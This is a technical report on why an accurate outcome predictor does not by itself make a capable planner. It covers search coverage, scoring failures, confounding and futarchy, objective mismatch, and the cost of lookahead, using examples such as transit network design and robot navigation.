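# When an accurate outcome predictor does and does not yield a capable planner

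## What a predictor supplies and what a planner still needs

An outcome predictor takes a situation and a proposed action or plan and outputs what would result. Examples include a traffic simulator and a neural network that has learned from video how objects move when a robot arm pushes them. A planner has to come up with the action. The usual way to build a planner out of a predictor is to propose many plans, predict the result of each, and carry out the one whose predicted result is best.

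How well a planner does by proposing plans and ranking them by predicted outcome varies widely, even when the predictor is perfect. Good plans are sometimes so rare that the planner never proposes one. If the predictor is imperfect, the planner may also propose a good plan but rank a worse one first because of a prediction error.

### Generate, predict, score, select

The basic procedure has five steps.

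1. A generator produces candidates, meaning actions or plans to compare. The generator can be a random number generator, a trained model or a person with a list.
2. The predictor takes each candidate and outputs its outcome.
3. A scoring rule turns each predicted outcome into a number, the candidate's score.
4. A selector keeps the candidate with the highest score.
5. The system carries that candidate out.

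The number of candidates that the system can score before it has to act is its search budget.

*Neural Network Dynamics for Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning with Model-Free Fine-Tuning* (2017), an early paper on robot control with neural networks, follows this recipe almost exactly. Its controller generates random action sequences, predicts the states each would lead to, adds up the rewards and picks the sequence with the highest total. It then executes only the first action and plans again, as a later section discusses. Choosing among random sequences this way is called "random shooting", which *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, describes as a simple approach for general nonlinear models. Newer systems that plan from camera images follow the same steps but predict and score outcomes differently. In *When Do Better Visual World Models Make Better Plans?* (2026),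 the model predicts each outcome as a compressed numerical summary of a scene, and the score measures how close that summary is to a summary of the goal.

The predictor supplies step 2, and sometimes most of step 3, when the predicted outcome is already the number someone cares about, such as ridership or profit. It does not supply the generator. Because the predictor only goes from plans to outcomes, the procedure can find a plan that achieves a desired outcome only by running the predictor repeatedly. For example, a perfect predictor for a combination lock would output whether any given combination opens the lock, but someone using it would still have to go through the combinations.

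Step 2 does let the system try actions without having to live with the results. In *Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, Moerland, Broekens and colleagues (2020) define a model by this property, which they call reversible access. The system can query any action in any situation, in any order, and return to the same starting point any number of times. In the real world, an agent has to continue from wherever its last action left it.

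### When one decision leads to the next

Unlike choosing a timetable, which is a single decision, driving a robot across a warehouse requires many decisions, each of which changes the situation in which the robot makes the next. The vocabulary for such problems comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains systems by reward.

The state is the situation at one moment, such as where the robot is, how fast it is moving, and where the shelves are. An action is something the robot can do at that moment. After each action, the world moves to a new state and the robot receives a reward, a number for how good that step was. The return is the total reward over the run. Moerland and colleagues write it as r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where γ is a discount between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The horizon is how many steps ahead a plan or search reaches.

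A candidate is usually a sequence of actions. The predictor predicts the state after the first action, uses that state to predict the next one, and repeats this until it reaches the horizon. The number of possible sequences grows quickly with the number of steps. With ten actions available at each step, there are a thousand possible three-step plans and ten billion possible ten-step plans.

A policy and a value function can also reduce the planner's work. A policy is a rule or network that maps a situation directly to an action, or to probabilities over actions, without comparing alternatives. It can serve as a generator because the actions it proposes are likely to be sensible. A value function estimates the total future reward from a state under some stated way of acting, so it can finish scoring a plan that stops short of the goal. Both usually come from separate training, and an outcome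 predictor contains neither in ready-made form.

Some planning problems can be solved without search. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, gives the textbook case from control engineering, in which the next state is a linear function of the current state and action, plus noise, and the objective to minimize is quadratic. Algebra then gives the best action directly, as a linear function of the state. This method requires access to the predictor's equations, and the equations must have a convenient form. With a large simulator or a neural network, a planner can usually do little more than test candidate actions and compare the predicted outcomes. Zhu writes more generally that once the dynamics are known, the main remaining challenge is planning and selecting actions.

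### Accurate predictions and good choices

A capable planner here means a system that reliably finds and carries out plans with good outcomes, across many tasks and within its search budget. The budget matters because almost any predictor would yield an excellent planner with unlimited search.

Prediction accuracy measures how close predicted outcomes come to real ones, on average, over some collection of plans, but the quality of a planner depends on the outcome of the one plan it picks. A forecaster that overestimates ridership by 20% on every timetable is inaccurate but still ranks the timetables in the correct order. *Not All Errors Matter* (2026) makes the general point that a learned model can be wrong about irrelevant details and still support good decisions, while a model with lower total error can fail because its errors fall on the variables that the decision depends on.

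Some direct evidence suggests that accuracy is a poor guide for choosing between models. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) compares three trained versions of one model on a simulated task of moving between two rooms. The version with the lowest one-step prediction error was the worst of the three at reaching distant goals. The comparison is small, and the versions also differed in how much history they took as input, so the cause is unclear. But *The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Chang, Henaff and colleagues, 2026) also found that adding search can make a system worse even when its model is highly accurate. In *IMWM* (Gao, Han and colleagues, 2026), a planner given the true dynamics of its simulated world still failed on some tasks.

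A capable general planner does seem to contain an accurate predictor. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that, if an agent can see the full state of its environment and does well enough on a sufficiently diverse set of simple goals, it must have learned an accurate predictive model of that environment, which an observer could in principle extract from its policy. It doesn't follow that an accurate predictor contains a planner. The old debate about oracles and agents, discussed near the end of this report, is about how much work it takes to get from one to the other.

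### The chance of trying a good plan

Fix a task, and call a plan good if its real outcome clears some bar. Let p be the chance that a single candidate from the generator is good. One candidate is then bad with probability 1 − p. If the generator draws n candidates independently, all of them are bad with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance that at least one is good is therefore

coverage = 1 − (1 − p)^n.

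*Foundations of the Scaling Law* (Zhao and Ren, 2026) uses this formula for language models that attempt a question several times, but the formula is not specific to language.

If each candidate plan has a small chance p of being good and the planner tries 1/p of them, the chance that all of them are bad is close to 1/e, or 37%, so coverage is about 63%. For example, if one plan in a hundred is good, 100 tries give a 63% chance of hitting at least one good plan, 300 give 95%, and about 460 give 99%. Halving p roughly doubles the number of tries needed for each of these chances.

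The value of p depends only on the generator and the task. Replacing a mediocre predictor with a flawless one therefore leaves coverage unchanged, unless the planner also uses the predictions to guide what it proposes next.

The formula holds for a single task, and people often misapply it by averaging p over many tasks. In a minimal example from Zhao and Ren, half the questions have p = 0 and half have p = 1. Two tries solve half the questions, but the formula gives three quarters when p is set to the average, 1/2.

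Real systems show the same effect on a larger scale. In *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models*, Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.4 nano, a small OpenAI language model, on 500 software repairs from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that checks each repair with hidden tests. A single attempt succeeded on 67.0% of the tasks. If every task had a 67% chance of success per attempt, eight independent attempts would solve 99.99% of the tasks at least once. In practice, eight attempts solved 79.0%, and sixteen solved 79.2%. Apparently the model had almost no chance of solving about a fifth of the tasks on any attempt.

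### Tried, and then selected

Trying a good plan is only half of it, because the planner also has to pick that plan over the others. A planner cannot select what it never tried, so the probability of success splits exactly into two factors:

P(success) = P(a good candidate was tried) × P(a good one was selected, given that one was tried).

When the first factor, coverage, is low, the typical fault is a search failure, in which the planner never tries a good plan that it would have scored above the one it chose. The second factor depends on the score. When this factor is low, the fault is a scoring failure, in which the planner scores a bad plan above a good one.

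The software-repair experiment measured both the generator and the selector. The selector was a set of language-model judges that compared the eight proposed repairs without seeing the hidden tests. At least one of the eight repairs worked on 79.0% of the tasks, and the full system solved 76.4%, so the judges picked a working repair about 97% of the time when there was one. Flawless judges would have added 2.6 percentage points. In 89% of the system's failures, none of the eight repairs worked, so the remaining 21 points of possible improvement could come only from a better generator.

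Better judging can raise the solve rate even when the candidates stay the same. In a second test, on repairs from a different model, Sunkaraneni and colleagues kept the same set of candidates, which contained a working repair on 79.2% of tasks, and let the judges look at the surrounding code. The solve rate rose from 67.0% to 69.6%.

Outside such controlled tests, raising one factor can lower the other. A larger n raises coverage, but it also brings in more bad candidates that the score might rank too highly. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) describes coverage climbing with more samples while the accuracy of the selected answer levels off. With a perfect predictor and a score that measures what the user wants, the second factor equals one, but coverage can still be anywhere from zero to one.

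### Five timetables and a whole network

Suppose a city's transit department has a forecaster that predicts exactly how many people will ride under any timetable or route map.

The staff have drafted five timetables and want the one that carries the most passengers. They run the forecaster on each and take the timetable with the highest forecast. This is enumeration, and it cannot go wrong here because the staff have tried every option and the ranking contains no errors. But the staff acted as the generator by drafting the options. If all five drafts are poor, the highest forecast only identifies the least poor one.

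Now the department asks for a new bus network. *Applications of deep reinforcement learning to urban transit network design* (2025) divides transit planning into laying out routes, setting how often buses run, and timetabling. Timetabling was easy in the example above only because somebody had already narrowed it to five options, and nobody has done that for the route map.

Poudel, Swaminathan and Li (2026), in *AlphaTransit*, worked out the size of this problem for Bloomington, Indiana. The map has 143 stops and junctions joined by 243 road links, and the planner must lay out 16 routes of 14 stops each, all starting from the central hub. There are about 3.4 roads to choose from at the hub and about 2.4 at each later stop, which makes roughly 124,000 possible routes. Choosing 16 of them gives about 10^82 networks if the routes are numbered, and still about 10^68 if their order is ignored.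 One simulation takes about eight seconds, so a single processor can simulate only about four million networks a year.

By the coverage formula, the difficulty of finding a good network depends on the share of networks that are good, rather than on the total number. Even with a perfect forecaster, if one random network in a million were good enough, a 63% chance of finding one would take a million simulations, or about three months. If it were one in a trillion, the same chance would take 250,000 years.

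Poudel and colleagues score every finished network on the same simulator, which stands in for the truth, so their comparison nearly holds prediction fixed. They measure the share of potential riders who board a bus in a scenario where 30% of trips go by transit. Networks drawn by random walks along the streets, with no ranking, served 36% of these riders. The city's existing network served 43%, though its designers also had to consider fairness and budgets. A genetic algorithm, which breeds new networks from the best earlier ones, reached 50% after roughly 5,000 simulations. AlphaTransit, which uses a trained neural network to decide which route extensions to explore, reached 55%.

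## Check which question the predictor answers

"Outcome predictor" can refer to at least four kinds of system, which leave very different amounts of work to the planner. Suppose a warehouse robot stands at a fork. Going left leads to a delivery worth 5 points. Going right leads to a second fork, where one branch leads to a delivery worth 10 points and the other is a dead end worth nothing. The robot's current policy always takes the dead end.

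| What the system predicts | Its answer about going right | Work left for the planner |
|---|---|---|
| The next state after one action | The robot will be at the second fork | Chain the predictions together, score the results and search over sequences |
| The result of a whole fixed plan | 10 for "right, then the good branch", 0 for "right, then the dead end" | Propose whole plans and compare them |
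| The value of an action if the present policy then takes over | 0 | Compare the present actions, and improve the later choices |
| The value of an action if the robot then acts as well as possible | 10 | Compare the present actions |

Robotics researchers usually use "world model" to mean a model that predicts the next state. *stable-worldmodel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) describes it as an encoder, which compresses an observation into a state, and a predictor, which takes a state and an action and outputs the next state. The planner then searches for the actions with the lowest total cost, using a cost function that has to be supplied separately.

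A predictor that takes whole plans removes the need to chain predictions together, but a fixed plan cannot react to what happens along the way. Suppose the 10-point delivery switched branches at random, and the robot could see which branch had it only on reaching them. Every fixed plan that starts by going right would then earn 5 on average, while a robot that looked before choosing a branch would earn 10.

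The last two rows of the table are value functions for a state s and an action a, usually written Qπ and Q*. With r for the immediate reward, s′ for the next state and γ for the discount, they satisfy

Qπ(s, a) = E[r + γ Qπ(s′, π(s′))]

Q*(s, a) = E[r + γ max over a′ of Q*(s′, a′)].

In the Qπ equation, the present policy π picks the next action, even if it chooses badly. A planner that chooses by Qπ at the first fork therefore goes left, which is worth 5, instead of right, which is worth 0. Qπ is still useful for improving the policy. At the second fork it gives 10 for the good branch and 0 for the dead end, so the robot can correct its policy there. Once the values are recomputed for the corrected policy, going right at the first fork is worth 10.

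The maximum in the Q* equation applies at every later state, so the value of 10 for going right already reflects a comparison of the two branches. Computing Q*, whether by training or by exhaustive calculation, includes the search over later steps, so the planner only has to compare the actions available now.

Comparing actions by their Q* values can still be the whole problem. If the transit department treats an entire bus network as one action, with no decisions after it, its perfect ridership forecast is already Q*. But the planner still has to find the network with the highest forecast among some 10^68 candidates.

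### Actions that go with success without causing it

All four kinds of prediction can come from data in which someone chose the actions for a reason. Suppose the transit department has records of 200 bus routes and wants to know whether express service helps a route meet its ridership target.

| Routes that met the target | Express service | Ordinary service |
|---|---|---|
| Dense districts | 48 of 80 (60%) | 14 of 20 (70%) |
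| Suburbs | 2 of 20 (10%) | 16 of 80 (20%) |
| All routes | 50 of 100 (50%) | 30 of 100 (30%) |

A predictor trained on these records and given only the type of service will forecast 50% for express routes and 30% for ordinary ones. Those forecasts will stay accurate as long as the department keeps assigning express service the same way. But in both kinds of district, express routes did ten percentage points worse than ordinary ones. The department had put express service mostly in dense districts, where routes tend to do well anyway. District type is a confounder, something that influences both the choice of action and the outcome.

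If district type is the only confounder, 35% of routes would meet the target with express service on every route (the average of 60% and 10%), and 45% would meet it with ordinary service on every route. A planner that ranked the two options by the accurate forecasts would choose the worse one.

Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026), in *ForecastBench-Sim*, separate three questions that a forecaster might answer about an outcome Y and an event X. P(Y) is the plain chance of Y. P(Y | X) is the chance of Y among cases where X happened, here 50%. P(Y | do(X)) is the chance of Y if someone steps in and makes X happen, here 35%. A planner needs the last one. Given a confounder z, the calculation above is

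P(Y | do(X)) = Σ P(Y | X, z) P(z), summed over the values of z.

The formula works only if z includes everything that influenced both the choice and the outcome, and you usually can't tell from the records alone whether it does. Choosing actions at random avoids this problem, so a robot model trained on random movements is fairly safe from confounding. Confounding remains a risk for a model trained on experts' decisions, and for a planner that uses such a model to find which plans usually accompany success (see the section on finding candidates).

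### The dispute over futarchy

Decision markets raise the same problem with people as the predictors. In a prediction market, traders buy contracts that pay $1 if some event happens, so the price estimates the event's probability. A conditional market refunds every bet unless a stated condition holds. The economist Robin Hanson proposed in 1999 that such markets could advise on decisions, and later named their use in government futarchy. A board might open one market on the company's share price if the chief executive leaves and another on the share price if the executive stays, then choose the option with the higher price.

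The blogger Dynomight argues in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* that these prices estimate P(Y | X), when the board needs P(Y | do(X)). If boards tend to fire executives after privately learning bad news, a firing is a sign of bad news, so traders will bid low in the "fired" market even if they think a new executive would do better. Hanson accepts that the two quantities can differ, and gives an example in *Decision Selection Bias* where the traders' own information favours firing the executive but the conditional prices favour keeping them. Hanson designed the example as a worst case and thinks the problem is rare overall.

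Dynomight also argues that binding the board to follow the market doesn't remove the problem. Suppose coin A lands heads 60% of the time, while traders think coin B has a 59% chance of always landing heads and a 41% chance of always landing tails. When the market closes, the organiser flips whichever coin has the higher price, pays $1 per contract if it lands heads, and refunds the contracts on the other coin. A is the better coin to flip, but traders who expect news about B before the close will pay more for B. If the news is good, B will be flipped and pay out, and if it's bad, A will be flipped and they'll get their money back. Bolton Bailey ran this as a real market, announcing which kind of coin B was a day before the close, and traders bid B far above A.

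By the close, prices in that market were right. In a harder version, the close and the news can each come on any day, and either is equally likely to come first. A trader who cares only about expected profit would value a B contract at a price p satisfying

p = ½ × 0.59 + ½ × (0.59 + 0.41p),

where 0.41p is the refund after bad news. The solution is about 74 cents, well above the 60 cents for A. If the market closes before any news, the organiser flips the worse coin. One reader of Dynomight's post had objected that overbidding stops once a contract looks likely to win, so that the best option still ends up with the highest price. The 74-cent coin is a counterexample, because that price already allows for the chance of an early close.

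In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson agrees that prices go wrong in both coin markets, and attributes this to new information arriving after traders set a price but before someone decides. To prevent this, the organisers can let insiders trade, announce the time of the decision just beforehand, and, if the timing is uncertain, hold a separate market before each possible decision time with "wait" as a third option. These seem like good fixes when the organisers control the timing and the insiders actually trade.

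Randomised decisions are a more general fix. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) explains that if the highest-priced action always wins, no scoring rule guarantees honest forecasts. According to *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (2026), Chen and colleagues showed in 2014 that honesty returns when every action has some chance of selection and the payments correct for that chance. If the organiser chooses action a with probability φ(a), and divides the forecaster's payment for that action by φ(a), the expected payment is

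Σ φ(a) × payment(a) / φ(a) = Σ payment(a).

The selection probabilities cancel, so a forecaster gains nothing by influencing the decision. Choosing the action at random also makes it independent of whatever the decision-maker privately knows.

The drawbacks are that an action with a 1% chance of being chosen needs payments a hundred times larger, and that the organisation must sometimes do something it believes is worse. Hanson suggests a milder version, which randomly rejects about 5% of the changes the market would otherwise have approved. This would give good estimates for leaving things as they are, but estimates for adopting a change could still be biased. A reader pointed out that the market on rejection would probably have to pay out only when the rejection was random.

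### Accurate forecasters and questions set by others

AI systems now forecast world events about as well as skilled people do. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI bots on the forecasting platform Metaculus. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a difference that chance could easily explain (p = 0.935). In the second quarter of 2025 they had led by 20 points. Individually, four of the ten professionals still beat every bot. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that by July AI agents had also become statistically indistinguishable from skilled human forecasters on ForecastBench, another forecasting test.

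In these contests, someone else writes the questions and a bot returns probabilities. To plan with such a bot, someone would have to supply candidate policies and ask about each one. The bot would also have to predict the effects of interventions well, and a high rank in a tournament about world events is only indirect evidence that it can.

More direct evidence comes from *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (Vivalt, 2026). Vivalt gave language models the registered plans of economics studies, nearly all of them randomised trials, and asked for the size of each effect. Because the trials were randomised, the correct answers are interventional. Vivalt tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 862 questions from 21 papers whose results came out after the model's knowledge cutoff. Its median error was 0.053 standard deviations. Its mean squared error was 0.021, compared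 with 0.040 for always guessing zero and 0.035 for guessing the average effect in the other papers.

That is a good result for ranking policies, although researchers had already judged these interventions worth a trial. Vivalt also notes that studies with detailed plans may be the easiest to forecast.

Language models did much worse in a simulated world. In *CivWorldBench*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) saved games of Freeciv, an open-source strategy game, at various points. They edited each save, for example by adding money to a treasury, and continued the game with and without the edit. Eleven language models then predicted the difference. Ten predicted its direction better than chance, but all eleven would have had smaller errors in size if they had predicted no effect. They also changed their forecasts about as much for placebo edits, which do almost nothing, as for real ones. Chance events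 in the game can't explain why the models did worse on size than a forecast of no effect, since that forecast scores zero however noisy the game is, and a reference system with a rulebook and tools scored above zero.

GLM-5.3 was the best of the eleven models at forecasting quantities in the ordinary course of a game, but it was among those that did worse than predicting no effect. When Li and colleagues used four of the models as advisers to a game-playing agent, Kimi K3 was the best of the four at ordinary forecasting, but its advice produced worse plans than the agent's own review did. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 forecast less accurately but gave better advice. Four advisers are too few to establish a pattern, though the result is consistent with the other evidence.

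The two studies' results may differ because economics has a large literature on similar interventions, while there is no comparable literature on edits to a saved game. An effect averaged over thousands of people is also easier to predict than the difference between two runs of one game.

### Candidates unlike the past data

Even a predictor that answers the interventional question can be wrong about the plans a search proposes. If one in a thousand recorded bus plans uses a lane running against traffic, a predictor that gets all of those plans wrong and everything else right has an error rate of 0.1% on the records. If a generator adds such lanes to half of its candidates, the same predictor's error rate on those candidates is 50%. Ranking the candidates by score can make this worse, because it favours those whose scores are too high.

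*WhatIf-Bench* (Ashok, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) measured how much forecasters' accuracy drops when input settings are unfamiliar. It used simulated data centres, power grids, road traffic and water networks. Each forecaster received a history of events that changed a system's inputs, then had to predict the response to one more event. Skill, measured as improvement over repeating the last value, ranged from 48% to 85% across models when the new event repeated settings from the history, and from −7% to 50% when it pushed the inputs beyond the range in the history.

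Linear regression fell the furthest, from 49% to −7%. Skill on unfamiliar settings also fell as events changed more inputs at once, which is a concern for a planner that combines changes freely. A longer history of events helped but didn't remove the differences between models. Someone choosing a predictor for a planner would learn more from testing it on plans the planner generates than from its average accuracy on old records.

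### What next-step training rewards

Most learned world models train on next-step prediction, which penalises every error in the next state according to its size, but planning depends on how errors affect the ranking of plans. Researchers call this objective mismatch.

For example, one model of a warehouse might predict the robot's position exactly at a narrow doorway but be off by 10 centimetres in the open hall. Another might be off by 2 centimetres everywhere, which at the doorway makes the difference between the robot getting through and not. If doorways are rare in the data, the second model has the lower average error, but it is worse for planning any trip through a doorway.

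Value-aware training tries to close the gap by penalising errors according to their effect on value. If P is the true distribution of next states, P̂ the model's prediction and V a value function, the loss for a state s and an action a is

( Σ [P̂(s′ | s, a) − P(s′ | s, a)] V(s′) )², summed over next states s′.

This loss penalizes a model heavily for confusing "through the door" with "stuck at the door", but not for confusing two states of equal value. However, the method needs a value function before the planner is any good, and the right value function depends on the task and the policy. A model that ignores the doorway because current deliveries never pass through it won't help plan later deliveries that do.

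### Turning a prediction into a score

Accurate predictions can still lead to bad plans if the scoring rule is wrong. Even with exact ridership forecasts, the transit department would rank timetables badly if it scored them by total ridership when the city's aim was to serve people without cars. In systems that plan from images, the score is often a distance between two lists of numbers, and it's much harder to tell whether that distance measures progress toward the goal.

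Singh (2026), in *The Objective Is the Bottleneck*, traced a large planning failure to a score of this kind. LeWorldModel compresses each image into 192 numbers and predicts how they change after an action. Singh tested a retrained copy of it on TwoRoom, a simulated arena of two rooms joined by a door. The planner used the cross-entropy method, which samples action sequences, keeps the best few and samples again around them. It scored each sequence by the squared distance between the numbers predicted for the end of the sequence and the numbers for an image of the goal. The planner reached 94% of goals 25 steps away but only 26% of goals 100 steps away.

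The predictor was still fairly accurate at long range. At 75 steps, its error was 19% of the error from assuming that nothing moves. The planner never looked more than 25 steps ahead, so for a more distant goal, the score had to account for all the steps that the planner didn't simulate.

The distance between two points' number lists was a poor measure of how far apart the points were in the arena. For points less than 20 units apart, the average distance between their lists was 15.9. For points 80 to 100 units apart it was 20.6, and beyond 150 units it fell slightly, to 19.9. Far from the goal, a move in the wrong direction could therefore improve the score. In 26 of the 37 failures, the robot finished farther from the goal than it had started. The 192 numbers did contain the information the planner needed, since a simple linear formula recovered the robot's position from them almost perfectly.

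Singh then changed the score without changing the model. Scoring by the distance between recovered positions raised success on the distant goals from 26% to 88%. Scoring with a small network that estimated the number of steps between two images raised it to 98%. That network had learned from pairs of frames in recorded runs, so its output is close to a value function for the behaviour in those runs. Unlike straight-line distance, its estimates also accounted for the wall. For points equally far apart, they were about 24% higher if the points were in different rooms.

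However, which score worked better depended on the predictor. With the original LeWorldModel weights, which predict the next step less accurately, straight-line distance raised success from 14% to 70%, while the step-counting network reached 34%. Singh attributes this to the states predicted with these weights drifting away from the states of real images, which degrades the network's output more than a linear formula's.

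The study also partly explains why the least accurate of three versions in the earlier comparison of these models was the best at reaching distant goals. Ranking four trained versions by their success on distant goals gave the same order as ranking them by how well the original score tracked true distance, while ranking them by one-step error did not.

These results come from one small environment, with 50 trials per result and one training run per version. The versions also differed in several training settings, so the cause of the distorted distances is unknown. Singh replaced the score in only two of the four versions, so the experiment doesn't show whether the most accurate predictor would plan best if all four had a good score.

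## Estimate how many candidate plans must be tried

If the predictor is perfect and the score measures exactly what the user wants, any remaining failures are search failures. The number of predictions the planner needs then depends on how rare good plans are and how much each failed attempt narrows the search.

### Exhaustive search with an ideal predictor

*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) starts with an agent that has an exact model of its environment. If there are finitely many actions, observations and steps, there are finitely many ways to behave, so the agent can evaluate them all in advance and adopt the best. Hutter calls the agent's optimality "obvious by construction".

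AIXI is Hutter's extension of this agent to unknown environments. It predicts using a weighted mixture of all computable environments, giving more weight to simpler ones and updating the weights as observations come in. It then picks the action with the highest expected total reward under the mixture. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) still treats universal AI of this kind as the theoretical endpoint of machine intelligence.

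No computer can run AIXI. *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) proves that finite computation cannot approximate it, although a version whose rewards are within some ε of the best can be approached in the limit. Hutter describes a bounded version, AIXItl, which does at least as well as any agent whose program is at most l bits long and takes at most t time per step. It needs about t · 2^l time per step. For programs of 100 bits, about a dozen characters of text, the factor 2^l is about 10^30. According to *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, all this computation still only guarantees better chess than a brute-force player with reasonable time per move, which plays very poorly.

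AIXI is also defined as separate from the environment it acts on. *Embedded Agency* (2019) points out that a real agent is part of its environment and smaller than it, so it cannot hold an exact model of the whole environment. The rest of this section ignores that problem and still assumes a perfect predictor.

Even in a small, fully known environment, the amount of computation depends heavily on how the agent organises the search. Suppose an agent has two actions and two possible observations at each of ten steps. A complete policy specifies an action for every history of observations. There are 1,023 such histories, so there are 2^1023 policies, or about 10^308. Expectimax search finds the same answer as trying every policy, but uses a tree with about a million endpoints (4^10). It works backward from the last step, averaging over what the environment might do and taking the best of the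 agent's own actions. This requires far less computation because the agent can choose an action after one history without reconsidering its choices after all the others. Each extra step still multiplies the number of endpoints by four.

### Guessing a long plan

Chang and colleagues use a simple example, the N-chain, to show how random search fails with a perfect model. A row of states leads to a reward at the far end. In each state, one of the A actions moves the agent forward, and all the others send it to a dead end that it can never leave. A plan of n steps therefore works only if every action in it is the right one, and a random plan works with probability A^−n. If the planner tries m random plans, the chance that at least one works is

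1 − (1 − A^−n)^m.

This is the coverage formula from earlier, with p = A^−n. With ten actions and 1,000 random plans, coverage is about 0.63 at a horizon of three steps and about 10^−7 at ten steps. Reaching 0.63 at ten steps would take ten billion plans, or just under three hours at a million plans per second. At fifteen steps, it would take 32 years at the same rate.

The example is hard because only one of the ten actions is acceptable at each step. If five were acceptable, a random ten-step plan would work with probability (5/10)^10, or about one in a thousand, and the same 1,000 plans would give a coverage of 62%. The number of actions is therefore a poor guide to difficulty unless one also knows what fraction of them are acceptable.

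In this example, the planner also has a perfect value function, which it applies to the state at the end of each random plan. That doesn't help, because nearly every plan ends in the dead end, where the value is zero. Chang and colleagues note that the planner could avoid the failure by acting on the value function directly. It would predict the result of each of the ten actions, take the one that leads to a state with non-zero value, and repeat. Ten steps would take 100 predictions. However, as with Q*, someone must already have searched the later steps.

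The planner can also shorten the search without a value function if the predictor outputs the state after every action. It can then detect that nine of the ten actions lead to the same dead end and stop exploring there. Trying all ten actions in each of the ten states along the chain, and all ten in the dead end, takes 110 predictions. Random search needs billions because it tests each ten-step plan separately and doesn't reuse what earlier predictions showed about the first step.

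Dynamic programming works whenever many plans pass through few states. It computes the best action for every state by working backward, and its running time grows only polynomially with the number of states, actions and steps. It becomes impractical when the number of states is astronomical, as it is for a bus network or a robot's camera images.

### Continuous actions

A robot's action is usually a list of real numbers, such as forces on its joints, so there are infinitely many plans, and the number that must be tried depends on the share of the space that good plans take up. Gao and colleagues prove a bound for this case. In their setup, a plan is a point in an m-dimensional cube with sides of length 1, and it succeeds if it lies within a distance ε of a hidden target. The target is equally likely to be anywhere in the cube. The planner may test n points, using earlier results to choose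 each one, and each test shows only whether that point succeeds. It then has to commit to a final point.

The proof is short. Until the planner hits the target region, every answer is "no", so it gains nothing that could make it change course. Its whole sequence of tests is therefore fixed in advance, apart from its own random choices. Each test succeeds only if the target lies in a ball of radius ε around the tested point. If c_m is the volume of a ball of radius 1 in m dimensions, that ball has volume c_m · ε^m. With n tests and a final choice, the balls together cover at most (n + 1) · c_m · ε^m of the cube, so

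P(success) ≤ (n + 1) · c_m · ε^m.

Gao and colleagues' planner tests 9,000 candidate plans each time it plans, in 30 rounds of 300. With ε = 0.1, the bound is above 1 in three dimensions, so it rules nothing out. It is 47% in five dimensions and about two in a million in ten. Even a five-step plan with two numbers per step has ten dimensions.

The bound is the same however accurate the predictor is, but it assumes that the planner gets only yes-or-no feedback from a black box, a predictor it can run but not inspect. Gao and colleagues call this assumption essential, since a planner that could read the rule could get the target directly from it. Graded feedback would also remove the obstacle. If each test returned the squared distance to the target, and the planner knew this, eleven well-placed tests would locate a target in ten dimensions exactly. Each test gives one equation, and subtracting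 one equation from the others leaves ten linear equations in ten unknowns.

The theorem is also a worst-case result. It shows that for any budget, some target region is small enough that the planner fails, but it doesn't show that real tasks have such small regions. The paper's experiment with exact dynamics, covered in the section on diagnosing failures, is better evidence that something similar happens in practice. The bound also assumes that the planner starts with no information about where the target is, so it doesn't apply to a planner that starts from a stored action close to the target. The next section discusses where such starting points come from.

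### What lookahead costs in general

Planning theorists usually measure how much work planning takes by counting calls to a simulator. The simulator takes a state and an action and returns a reward and a next state, drawn at random with the correct probabilities. It is a perfect predictor for a world that involves chance.

Kearns, Mansour and Ng (2001), in *A Sparse Sampling Algorithm for Near-Optimal Planning in Large Markov Decision Processes*, found a way to plan with such a simulator at a cost that doesn't depend on the number of states at all. From the current state, their algorithm

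1. calls the simulator C times for each of the k actions,
2. does the same from every state that comes back, down to a depth of H steps,
3. works back up the tree, averaging over the C samples for each action and taking the best action at each state.

The tree has about (kC)^H branches. Its size doesn't depend on the number of states because the algorithm needs only the average value of what follows an action, and a sample can estimate an average well even when it misses almost all the possible next states. Opinion polls work in countries of any size for the same reason.

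The method's weakness is that the number of branches grows exponentially with depth. With two actions and three samples of each, looking three steps ahead takes 216 branches and looking ten steps ahead takes 60 million. The theorem's guarantee requires far more. With two actions, rewards of at most 1 per step and a discount of 0.9, the largest possible return is 10. To guarantee a policy within 1 point of the best, the theorem's formulas require a depth of 79 and about 55 billion samples per action at every node, which makes a tree of roughly 10^870 branches. Kearns and colleagues suggest sampling less at deeper levels, which reduces the running time to about its square root. They also suggest merging branches that reach the same state and using an estimated value function instead of zeros at the bottom of the tree.

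In general, no algorithm can avoid a search that grows exponentially with the planning horizon, H. Kearns and colleagues prove this with a tree in which every state has two actions leading to two new states, and only one endpoint, chosen at random H steps down, gives a reward. Nothing along the way indicates where the reward is, so any planner that reliably does well needs a number of simulator calls proportional to 2^H. *Local Planning*, a set of lecture notes, gives the same argument for A actions, where the number of calls is proportional to A^H, and shows that plain lookahead nearly matches this bound when the environment is deterministic. Unlike in the N-chain, no two paths in this tree meet, so the planner has no repeated states to merge.

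### Good features may not be enough

The hidden-reward tree has no pattern for a planner to use. Real problems usually have one, and engineers have long tried to exploit it by describing each state with a few informative numbers, called features. For a bus network, these might include the number of homes near a stop and the average wait. Suppose the optimal value of every action in every state is exactly a weighted sum of d known features. The planner then has only d unknown weights to find, and once it has them, it can choose the best action in any state without looking ahead.

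The planner can't measure optimal values directly. The simulator returns only the immediate reward and the next state, so to measure an action's value under optimal play, the planner would have to play optimally from there on. If it could measure these values directly, a modest number of measurements should be enough to find d weights, as in fitting a line to points.

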